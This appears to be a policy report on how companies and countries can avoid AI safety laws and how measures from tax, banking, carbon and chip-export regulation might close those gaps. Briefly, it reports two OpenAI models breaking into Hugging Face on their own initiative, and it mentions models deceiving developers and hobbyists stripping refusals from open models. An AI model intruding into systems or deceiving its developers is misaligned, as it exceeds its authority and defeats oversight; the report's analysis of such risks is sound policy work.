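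Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance costs as much as €400,000 for some AI systems and models. A company with €10 billion in turnover would risk a fine of up to €300 million for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Assuming the maximum fine, breaking the law to save €400,000 would pay only if the chance of getting caught were below about 0.13 per cent. Large companies therefore have much more reason to look for lawful ways to avoid the cost of compliance than to break the law.

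The taxonomy lists possible ways to avoid the act. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance when they wrote, so they drew their precedents from cases involving seeds, whales and cars. Adding something like a human reviewer might not take a product outside the act, because a court could decide that it is still an AI system.

### Developers and users abroad

The EU act applies to any provider that supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. A developer can avoid it by staying out of that market. If another company builds the model into a product for Europe, the original developer remains responsible unless it has explicitly excluded the EU, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If the developer has excluded the EU, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines make the company that brought the model to Europe responsible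 for it. That company may lack the training records and expertise to assess the model.

The act's reach also depends on where customers are. A model that its developer offers everywhere except Europe is not covered by the rules on general-purpose models, even if a customer in another country uses it to attack a European hospital's computers. Nobody has documented a developer leaving the EU to avoid the systemic-risk duties, though Meta and Apple have held back some AI products there.

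The RAISE Act would apply to a Chinese developer with a chatbot available in New York if its model and revenue were large enough. But New York would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American staff, bank accounts or investors, just as federal regulators would with an offshore crypto exchange in the same position.

### Models used only inside the company

Developers usually use a model themselves before they sell it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. He also cites a 2026 report by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, which found that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones.

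Internal use of AI models carries its own risks. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that staff often work with versions that have not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An internal model may also have access to the company's code and permission to start training runs, which no customer's chatbot would have. Users and outside researchers can't report problems with a model they have never seen.

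It is an open question whether the EU act applies to this kind of use. Suppose an American company's engineers use an unreleased model to write code for its successor. Pistillo's analysis suggests different answers depending on where they work:

- If staff in the company's Paris office use it, the act plausibly applies, because it covers people who use AI systems in the EU and systems that a company puts into service "for own use".
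- If staff in California use it and send the results to colleagues in Paris, the act may apply because it covers some systems whose output people use in the EU.
- If neither the system nor its output reaches Europe, the act has no obvious way to apply.

Those provisions concern AI systems, meaning finished tools built around a model. The systemic-risk duties apply to the model itself, and only once its provider has placed it "on the market". A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the act, partly closes this gap by treating a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

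The dispute therefore depends partly on whether writing code for the next commercial model is essential to providing a product. Kwon and Casper think the act would cover most models in operational use inside companies. Pistillo finds system integration the stronger argument for covering them, but still considers the question open. No court has ruled on it.

Even if the act does apply, regulators would see little. Kwon and Casper found that companies following the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models must give regulators a detailed report when they put a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly receive a general description of its safety procedures.

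California's SB 53 and New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* directly address AI developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must explain how they manage the risks of this use and send the state a confidential summary of their assessments, normally every three months. California lets a company set a different schedule if it is reasonable, while New York requires the regulator to agree to it. Both laws make companies review their safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. The states have no independent way to check the summaries they receive.

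Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model require new disclosures. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to trigger a disclosure.

The incident reporting rules in both American laws are narrow. They count the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft under that heading if nobody had yet been harmed. Losing control of a model also counts only if it kills or injures someone, although the laws separately cover a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

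In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on their own initiative. The Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The European Commission could not enforce the act's duties at the time, so the case is weak evidence about how reporting works now.

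Companies' internal use of unreleased models is well documented, but nobody has shown that a company kept a model in-house to avoid a safety law. Companies have other reasons to keep models in-house, including testing them before release.

### Capability gained outside the counted training run

A company can improve an existing model for much less than it cost to train. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a developer's own fine-tuning toward its compute total, but someone who modifies another company's model becomes a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ FLOP themselves. In the EU, a modifier takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

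If the original model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could use 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to modify it without passing the one-third threshold. That is 50 per cent more than the amount at which the act presumes that a new model poses systemic risk. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still treat that company as a provider. Most fine-tuning uses far less compute, and the Commission deliberately set the threshold high to spare small developers.

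Developers can also train a model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. According to the New York State Senate's text, the original RAISE bill would have covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. The amended law has no such clause, so it covers a distilled model only if the model's own training passes 10²⁶ FLOP.

This gap matters because several laboratories have reported outsiders extracting their models' outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, about 13 million of which it attributed to MiniMax. The same month Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy the reasoning of its Gemini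 models, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models.

The companies wrote these reports themselves, and Anthropic used its report to argue for strict chip controls, which would also hold back its rivals. The companies can count exchanges and accounts but can't observe how much the copied answers improved another model, so the reports are good evidence that large-scale extraction takes place and much weaker evidence of how much capability it transferred. Nothing in them suggests that anyone copied outputs to stay below a legal threshold. Developers do it because it is cheaper than developing the same abilities themselves.

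Including the compute used to generate the copied answers in the training total would hardly change the result. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and each token took 10¹² FLOP to produce, the total would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.3 per cent of the EU threshold. A compute threshold measures a developer's own work, so it doesn't capture what the developer gains through distillation from work that another has already done. To cover distillation, a law would have to address where the training data came from, as the original New York bill in effect did.

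Models can also become more capable by using more compute when they answer. A reasoning model can solve some problems in an hour that it would get wrong in a minute. None of the three laws counts this compute towards its threshold. The EU's code of practice treats a large increase in it as a possible reason to update a safety report, but only for models the act already covers. Barnett thinks governments may eventually have to monitor how developers run models as well as how they train them. He adds that if reaching dangerous capability this way takes a lot of compute, it may be feasible only in large data centres that governments can already watch.

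### Open-weight models

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download it, change it and run it privately. The EU act exempts many free and open-source models from some duties, but not those with systemic risk. Developers that charge for commercial use lose the exemption. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains the conditions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no open-weight exemption, so a developer above their thresholds must publish the same report whether it releases weights or sells access.

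Most of what happens after someone downloads an open model falls outside these laws. If a regulator orders a company to withdraw a hosted chatbot, the chatbot stops working, but if the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open model, the copies already on users' computers would keep working. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it may take only a few. A user who modifies the model usually stays far below the one-third and 10²⁶ FLOP thresholds.

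Hobbyists regularly publish versions of open models that no longer refuse harmful requests, and they seldom have any duty under the three laws to assess the result. The laws never covered these hobbyists, so this is not avoidance. Because the laws can have little effect after the developer's pre-release assessment, that assessment needs to consider what others could do with the model.

### Promises that depend on rivals

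Company commitments cover some of what the laws omit, because they can apply to any model a company builds, at any stage and in any country. But the leading developers have reserved the right to do less if their competitors do less:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version it published in April 2025, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards more protective.
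- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, presents some measures as recommendations for the whole industry. Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a policy that separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It would still consider delaying development if it had a significant lead and judged the risk of catastrophe to be significant.

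The companies defend these provisions with a version of the leakage argument. If a careful developer stops and a careless one continues, customers and researchers may move to the careless one, and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. It can also be argued that conditional promises are more honest, because a company misleads people when it makes an absolute promise it would abandon under pressure. Rivals and governments can also see from a conditional promise what it would take for the company to keep it.

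Critics can answer that the company itself judges whether a rival's safeguards are comparable, just when it has most to gain from deciding that they are not. The conditions can also lead companies to drop safeguards one after another. Suppose three companies each promise to keep a safeguard as long as the others do. If one drops it, the second may follow, and the third then has two competitors without it. A developer that no safety law reaches could start this process and weaken the voluntary standards of companies that the laws do cover, even if no customer or researcher moves.

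When a developer relaxes a safeguard to match a rival, it does little extra harm if the danger depends on the least restrained developer, but it does more if harms from different developers add up, as with fraud and ordinary cybercrime. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk addresses this problem in principle, but nobody outside the company has to agree with its assessment.

SB 53 turns these promises into legal duties, but only as the company has written them. A large developer must follow its own published framework, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that uses an exception already in its framework may not be modifying the framework, so it might owe no justification. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment would matter more in that case, because a company that breaks its own framework breaks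 the law. The RAISE Act will apply the same rules in New York.

The EU act gives companies less room because its duty to reduce systemic risk has no exception for what rivals do. However, developers that have signed the code of practice set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Commission would have to challenge those criteria if it thought competition had made them too loose.

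## Measures that extend a rule's reach, and how well they have worked

Regulators of taxes, banks and carbon emissions have faced gaps like those in the AI laws. They have tried signing up more countries, matching one another's rules, charging for imports, putting pressure on suppliers that everyone needs, and checking compliance directly.

### Wider membership: tax information

Until 2009 most tax havens refused to share customers' bank details with foreign tax authorities. That April the G20 group of large economies threatened sanctions against any haven that did not sign at least 12 treaties on sharing information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year.

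*The End of Bank Secrecy* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) studied deposits in 13 havens, broken down by the depositors' home country. After a haven signed a treaty with a country, deposits from that country fell by about 11 per cent. But that country's residents held more in havens that had no treaty with it, and total deposits in havens were the same two years after the crackdown began. This suggests leakage close to 100 per cent, although the data also include companies' deposits, which the treaties did not target.

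Each haven had to sign only 12 treaties, which left depositors many places to move their money. A complete network between 52 havens and some 220 countries and territories would have needed about 11,000 treaties. Nearly a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, which counted toward the 12 but required them to share little useful information. In recordings that became public, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

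The treaties were also weak where they applied, because a government had to document its suspicion of a particular taxpayer before it could ask for information. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

In 2014 the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, designed a stronger system, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks identify their foreign customers, and governments send the details to each customer's home country every year without waiting for a request. More than 100 countries, including all the large havens, began doing this in 2017 and 2018. The United States did not join and has its own law, the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Information often flows to the US from foreign banks but not in the other direction, according to the Tax Observatory's *Offshore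 Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (2026).

Early evidence suggested that money was moving to the United States, which had stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, estimated that deposits in havens fell by 11.9 per cent, or $46 billion, compared with deposits in other countries. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9 per cent, or $60 billion. The American rise was 130 per cent of the fall in the havens, but this ratio is an uncertain measure of leakage because the two estimates come from separate comparisons and some of the money that reached America may have come from elsewhere. The data also end in September 2017, before Switzerland and most other countries had sent their first reports.

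Later research using tax records is more encouraging. Boas, Johannesen and colleagues (2026), in *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World*, matched about 650,000 bank reports a year to the tax returns, wealth and money transfers of the whole Danish population. They estimate that Danes brought home about 40 per cent of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden abroad and began declaring another 20 per cent, while a further 10 per cent was still undeclared but could now be found by auditors. Together these changes cut the offshore tax gap by about 70 per cent, though the final 10 points depend on the tax authority carrying out the audits.

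Casi and colleagues tracked where deposits were, while the Danish researchers tracked whether the tax authority could see the wealth. An account can stay in Switzerland and still be fully taxed. The American gap may also matter more to some countries than to Denmark. Boas, Collin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS*, found relatively little reported foreign wealth for Canada and Brazil, and suggest that their residents may hold more of it in the United States.

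Countries that join do not always enforce the standard. When Danes moved money to or from their own foreign accounts, the foreign bank failed to send the required report in close to 30 per cent of cases. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) describes research that found no response to the standard in havens that enforced it weakly. It also reports that about 9 per cent of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, some $45 billion, went into British property, which the standard did not cover. Governments plan to start exchanging information on property and crypto-assets in 2028, but only 50 countries have committed to the property scheme and 75 to the crypto-asset scheme.

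A 70 per cent reduction is a very good result for tax, but it would be much less reassuring from an agreement that limits the largest AI training runs. If one country with plenty of chips stayed out, as the United States did with the reporting standard, the largest run in the world could go ahead there.

### Reciprocity: bank capital buffers

Britain's capital requirements lost about a third of their effect because foreign banks' branches followed their home countries' rules. The Basel Committee, in which national bank supervisors agree common standards, addressed this problem in 2010 when it introduced the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that a country can require when lending is growing too fast. Under the committee's reciprocity rule, a bank applies the buffer rate of the country where the borrower is, and the bank's own supervisor enforces it.

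Suppose a German bank makes 80 per cent of its loans in Germany, where the countercyclical capital buffer is zero, and 20 per cent in Norway, where it is 2.5 per cent. The bank must hold extra capital equal to 0.5 per cent of all its loans, and it can't reduce that amount by lending to Norwegians from Frankfurt instead of Oslo. According to the Bank for International Settlements' *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* and its related guidance, supervisors must match each other's buffers only up to 2.5 per cent. If a country sets a higher rate, foreign banks can lend there without holding the excess unless their own supervisors choose to match it.

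Capital buffers bind banks, but a company that borrows from them can still get round the rule. Imbierowicz, Loeffler and colleagues, in *When foreign capital buffers come home*, followed German multinationals with subsidiaries in countries that raised their buffers between 2014 and 2019. Bank lending to an affected subsidiary fell by about 10.6 per cent for each percentage point of buffer, but the German parent then lent the subsidiary enough to replace all the lost credit.

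The parent borrowed more in Germany to pay for this, and its estimated chance of default rose by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly a quarter of the average. The foreign buffer moved some of the risk to Germany, whose own buffer was zero throughout. The results held when the researchers compared the affected parents with similar companies whose subsidiaries were elsewhere. They apply only to multinationals, because a local firm in Norway has no German parent to turn to.

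*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes an AI version of the Basel system. National agencies would collect reports on the models that laboratories use internally and require stronger safeguards when a model combines heavy training compute with more autonomy and reach. Each agency would supervise its own laboratories and recognise the others' work, without a global regulator. In a fully reciprocal version, if Britain required outside testing of AI agents that operate its power grid, an American agency would enforce that requirement on American developers.

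Basel could rely on supervisors that already licensed banks and on a common way of measuring capital, and AI has neither. Mehta acknowledges that the two US agencies he has in mind cannot currently compel laboratories to report incidents, and he describes some of the weights in his safety measures as placeholders. A reciprocity rule for AI would also need to cover corporate groups. Otherwise a laboratory could respond to a strict rule on one subsidiary by moving the work to another, much as the German parents moved the borrowing.

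### Charges at the border: the EU's carbon levy

The EU makes its factories buy permits for their carbon emissions, which gives foreign factories that pay no carbon price an advantage. For years it limited leakage, the shift of production and emissions abroad, by giving exposed industries many of their permits free. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is gradually replacing the free permits. Since January 2026, companies that import steel, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen or electricity have owed a charge for the emissions from making them. The charge follows the price of EU permits, and importers can deduct a carbon price already paid in the country of origin.

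The levy rises as the free permits are phased out. Suppose a foreign steel mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, permits cost €80 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and European mills get free permits based on a benchmark of 1.4 tonnes. In 2026 European mills receive 97.5 per cent of the benchmark, or about 1.37 tonnes, so the importer pays only for the remaining 0.63 tonnes, about €50 per tonne of steel. By 2034, when free permits end, the importer will pay for all 2 tonnes, or €160.

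Economists can learn little about leakage from the first year because the charge is still small and importers will not start buying certificates for their 2026 imports until February 2027. A fall in imports early in the year could also be the result of companies stocking up in 2025.

There are better signs that the levy encourages other governments to act. If an exporting country charges its own factories for carbon, it keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. Turkey, a large exporter of steel and cement to Europe, passed a law in 2025 to set up an emissions trading scheme. It had other reasons besides the levy, including its own climate target.

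The European Union's carbon levy on imports will leave gaps even when it is fully in force. It does not help a European mill that loses customers in Egypt to a dirtier competitor. Importers can also avoid it by buying finished goods that it does not yet cover, such as car parts, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding about 180 such products. A foreign company with a clean mill and a dirty one can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, leaving its total emissions unchanged. California has had to guard against similar reshuffling since 2013, when it began charging for the carbon in imported electricity.

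The nearest AI equivalent is to set conditions for selling in a market, as the EU's AI Act does. Compliance is harder to check for AI than for steel, which customs officers can weigh and whose mills inspectors can visit. An AI model's answers cross borders as data, and nobody can tell from an answer how carefully the developer tested the model. Reshuffling would also be easy, because a developer could offer Europeans a well-tested model while its own engineers used a riskier one elsewhere.

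### Chokepoints: payments, chip factories and cloud operators

Under FATCA, a foreign bank that refuses to report its American customers faces a 30 per cent tax on many of the payments it receives from the United States. Few international banks can afford that, and almost all financial institutions have agreed to report. Denmark has no such leverage over a bank in Singapore and relies on Singapore's government to make the bank comply, which may help to explain the missing reports.

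The power to extend a rule through a chokepoint belongs mainly to the government that controls it, which can use it selectively. Under FATCA, the United States gets information about its own taxpayers without having to give other countries the same in return. New York's regulator used a similar dependence on dollars against Binance. But people can still avoid the chokepoint by choosing other assets, and Casi and colleagues cite research that found Americans moved money into property and art after FATCA.

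Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Because so few companies are involved, governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre or, as a last resort, stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten think secret factories could not make leading chips for the next few years. Either measure would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, and would give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain.

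One way to regulate chips that are already abroad is through cloud operators. A government can usually claim jurisdiction over its own companies wherever they operate, so Washington could require an American company running a data centre in Malaysia to keep records or refuse certain customers. To estimate how far this power extends, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States.

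| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other identified | 22% | 11% | 19% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The United States has an estimated 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity. If American companies also ran 48 per cent of the rest, US law could reach about 76 per cent. This figure is rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power and their data end in 2024, before the largest recent AI projects. They also count companies such as Equinix, which often rents space and electricity to customers who bring their own servers. Equinix may not know what those servers are doing.

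A government may also be unable to use the jurisdiction it claims. The host country may forbid the operator to hand over records, leaving the company to break one law or the other. Governments that built data centres at home to reduce their dependence on the United States would have more reason to replace American operators if Washington used those operators to enforce its rules. The November 2026 chip rule instead attaches duties to American chips, whoever runs the data centre.

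### Verification: what is possible now

Most of these measures fail if nobody can check compliance. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examined ten ways to check on exported chips. They think the US government, exporters or independent auditors could introduce each one within about a year. The table gives their ratings for seven.

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
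|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Partly | Low | Low |
| Inspecting the data centre in person | Yes | High | High |
| Inspecting it by video | Partly | Medium | Moderate, mainly during setup |
| Asking the buyer to return randomly chosen chips | No | High | Moderate |
| Checking location from response times | No | High | Low |
| Investigating who owns the buyer | Yes | Medium | Low |
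| Auditing how much computing a cloud company gives each customer | No | Medium | Moderate |

The location check relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 4 milliseconds of asking, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A slow answer proves little, since a congested network also causes delays, but a fast one is hard to fake if the key stays inside the chip. The check does not work while chips are in transit or in storage.

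Random return requests can reveal whether a buyer has secretly resold chips. If a buyer has resold 10 per cent of its 2,000 chips and an auditor asks for 30 chosen at random, the chance that the buyer still has all 30 is about 4 per cent. If the buyer has resold only 1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent, so the method is better at finding large diversions than small ones.

The usual in-person inspections can fail, as the Super Micro case suggests. Avellar and Grunewald recommend switching machines on, examining labels for tampering and checking the identity of everyone present against a list supplied in advance. Video inspections are cheaper, but a dishonest operator could stage one or use AI to generate the footage. BIS has too few staff to do many of these inspections itself, even if Congress grants the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it. Avellar and Grunewald would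 rely on private auditors, but there is no system for accrediting them yet.

Location checks don't identify who is using a chip, so enforcing limits on remote access requires customer records. Auditors would see which companies use a data centre and how much computing they buy, information many customers consider confidential. Checking what customers use the computing for would be even more intrusive, because the details of a training run are among a developer's most valuable secrets.

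### Finding hidden chips

Registration is easiest for chips not yet made. Epoch AI has estimated that there are 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to small known companies and unidentified owners. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may still be unknown. The large data centres that Epoch AI had located contained only 15 per cent of the chips.

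Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. Under the assumptions used earlier for rented chips, a hidden cluster just below this size could perform about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. That is three times the EU's threshold, and the cluster could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ in about ten months. Satellite images alone therefore can't enforce a limit at either level.

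The problem grows as developers learn to train capable models with less compute. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips would be the first part of a treaty to fail, because a smaller data centre looks more like an ordinary building. Tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would hold up better. If a treaty took effect soon, inspectors would have fewer hidden chips to find, and the sites holding them would be larger.

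### What needs new hardware

A more ambitious approach would build verification and enforcement into the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor could certify that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without revealing the rest of the work, and could disable the chip if its owner broke the rules.

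Rival governments would have to trust the device. Cryptographers have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening encryption standards, and a country might similarly suspect that the device's designers had left a secret way in. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly, or putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, which would have to agree before the chip did anything. Inspectors would watch the factories and take some finished devices apart. If they tested one in every thousand and someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one.

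These devices would not cover the millions of chips already in use, which a treaty would have to register, retire or monitor in some other way. The power to switch chips off also raises harder questions of sovereignty than an inspection does, because a government that relies on AI for its hospitals or its army would be reluctant to let foreigners disable it. Even milder proposals can cause trouble. In July 2025, while American lawmakers were proposing to require location tracking, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

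### Chips, weights and tokens

A rule's reach over activity that moves easily between countries depends on whether the activity relies on an identifiable company with something to lose. The reporting standard reduced tax evasion, even though bank deposits are easy to move, because people need banks to hold their money and governments can punish banks. The same condition applies to model weights, tokens and financial contracts, which move slightly more easily than deposits and, unlike chips, can cross borders in seconds.

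Controls on cloud operators could limit mass use of a dangerous AI model, because serving millions of users requires large data centres that a government can regulate. They would do little about a small group that had already obtained the model's weights, since running a copy takes only a few chips.

There is a similar split with tokens. An exchange that holds its customers' tokens resembles a bank, and governments have already begun extending tax reporting to such companies. People who keep tokens in their own wallets don't need such a company, and neither the measures above nor a DAO's lock-ups would easily reach a private payment between two of them.

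The border levy and Basel reciprocity are less useful models for AI than tax reporting is, because they rely on quantities that officials know how to measure, such as tonnes of carbon and percentages of capital. The only comparable quantity for AI is compute, which is an imperfect guide to a model's abilities.

### Treaties and the Manchester Compact

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would cover AI development worldwide. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a "pause button" that would combine limits on chip production, a global registry and chips that can't exceed a set amount of compute. They accept that some of the technology isn't ready and that governments have yet to agree. When Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight such proposals, they found more attention to monitoring known data centres than to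 finding hidden ones, which they expect to be the first task to fail. Their comparison leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which may be the larger obstacle.

In a November 2026 speech, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

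The G20 includes the United States and China, where nearly all the leading developers are based, so a compact that both accepted would cover most of the largest training runs. It does not include Singapore, Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, which host large data centres. The G20's record on tax is mixed. In 2009 it demanded that tax havens sign a minimum number of treaties, and money moved to havens that the treaties didn't cover. In 2013 it endorsed near-universal automatic reporting, and Danish tax evasion fell sharply. The compact is likely to matter only if its promise of independent checks becomes a duty to admit inspectors, with a penalty for countries that refuse.

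### When companies agree among themselves

Laboratories could act sooner than governments by agreeing to keep the same safeguards. Their current promises allow each company to do less if its rivals do, and an agreement would address that weakness. But competition law restricts agreements between rivals, including some that the companies believe are good for the public.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers accuse the companies of an illegal agreement, based on their leaders' public support for slowing AI development. Such an agreement could harm customers by leaving them with weaker products or higher prices. But US law generally requires evidence of an agreement, and several executives can publicly call for a slowdown without having made one.

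The threat of a lawsuit by subscribers can discourage cooperation even if they would lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust*, which the US Chamber of Commerce published in November, most of the competition experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

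Guidance on competition law could make it safer for companies to share information about dangerous capabilities or stolen models. It would give less protection to an agreement to delay products, which is much closer to what competition law is meant to prevent. A law requiring the delay would largely avoid this problem, because companies would be following a government decision rather than an agreement among themselves. It would also bind laboratories that refused to join such an agreement, provided they were within the government's jurisdiction.
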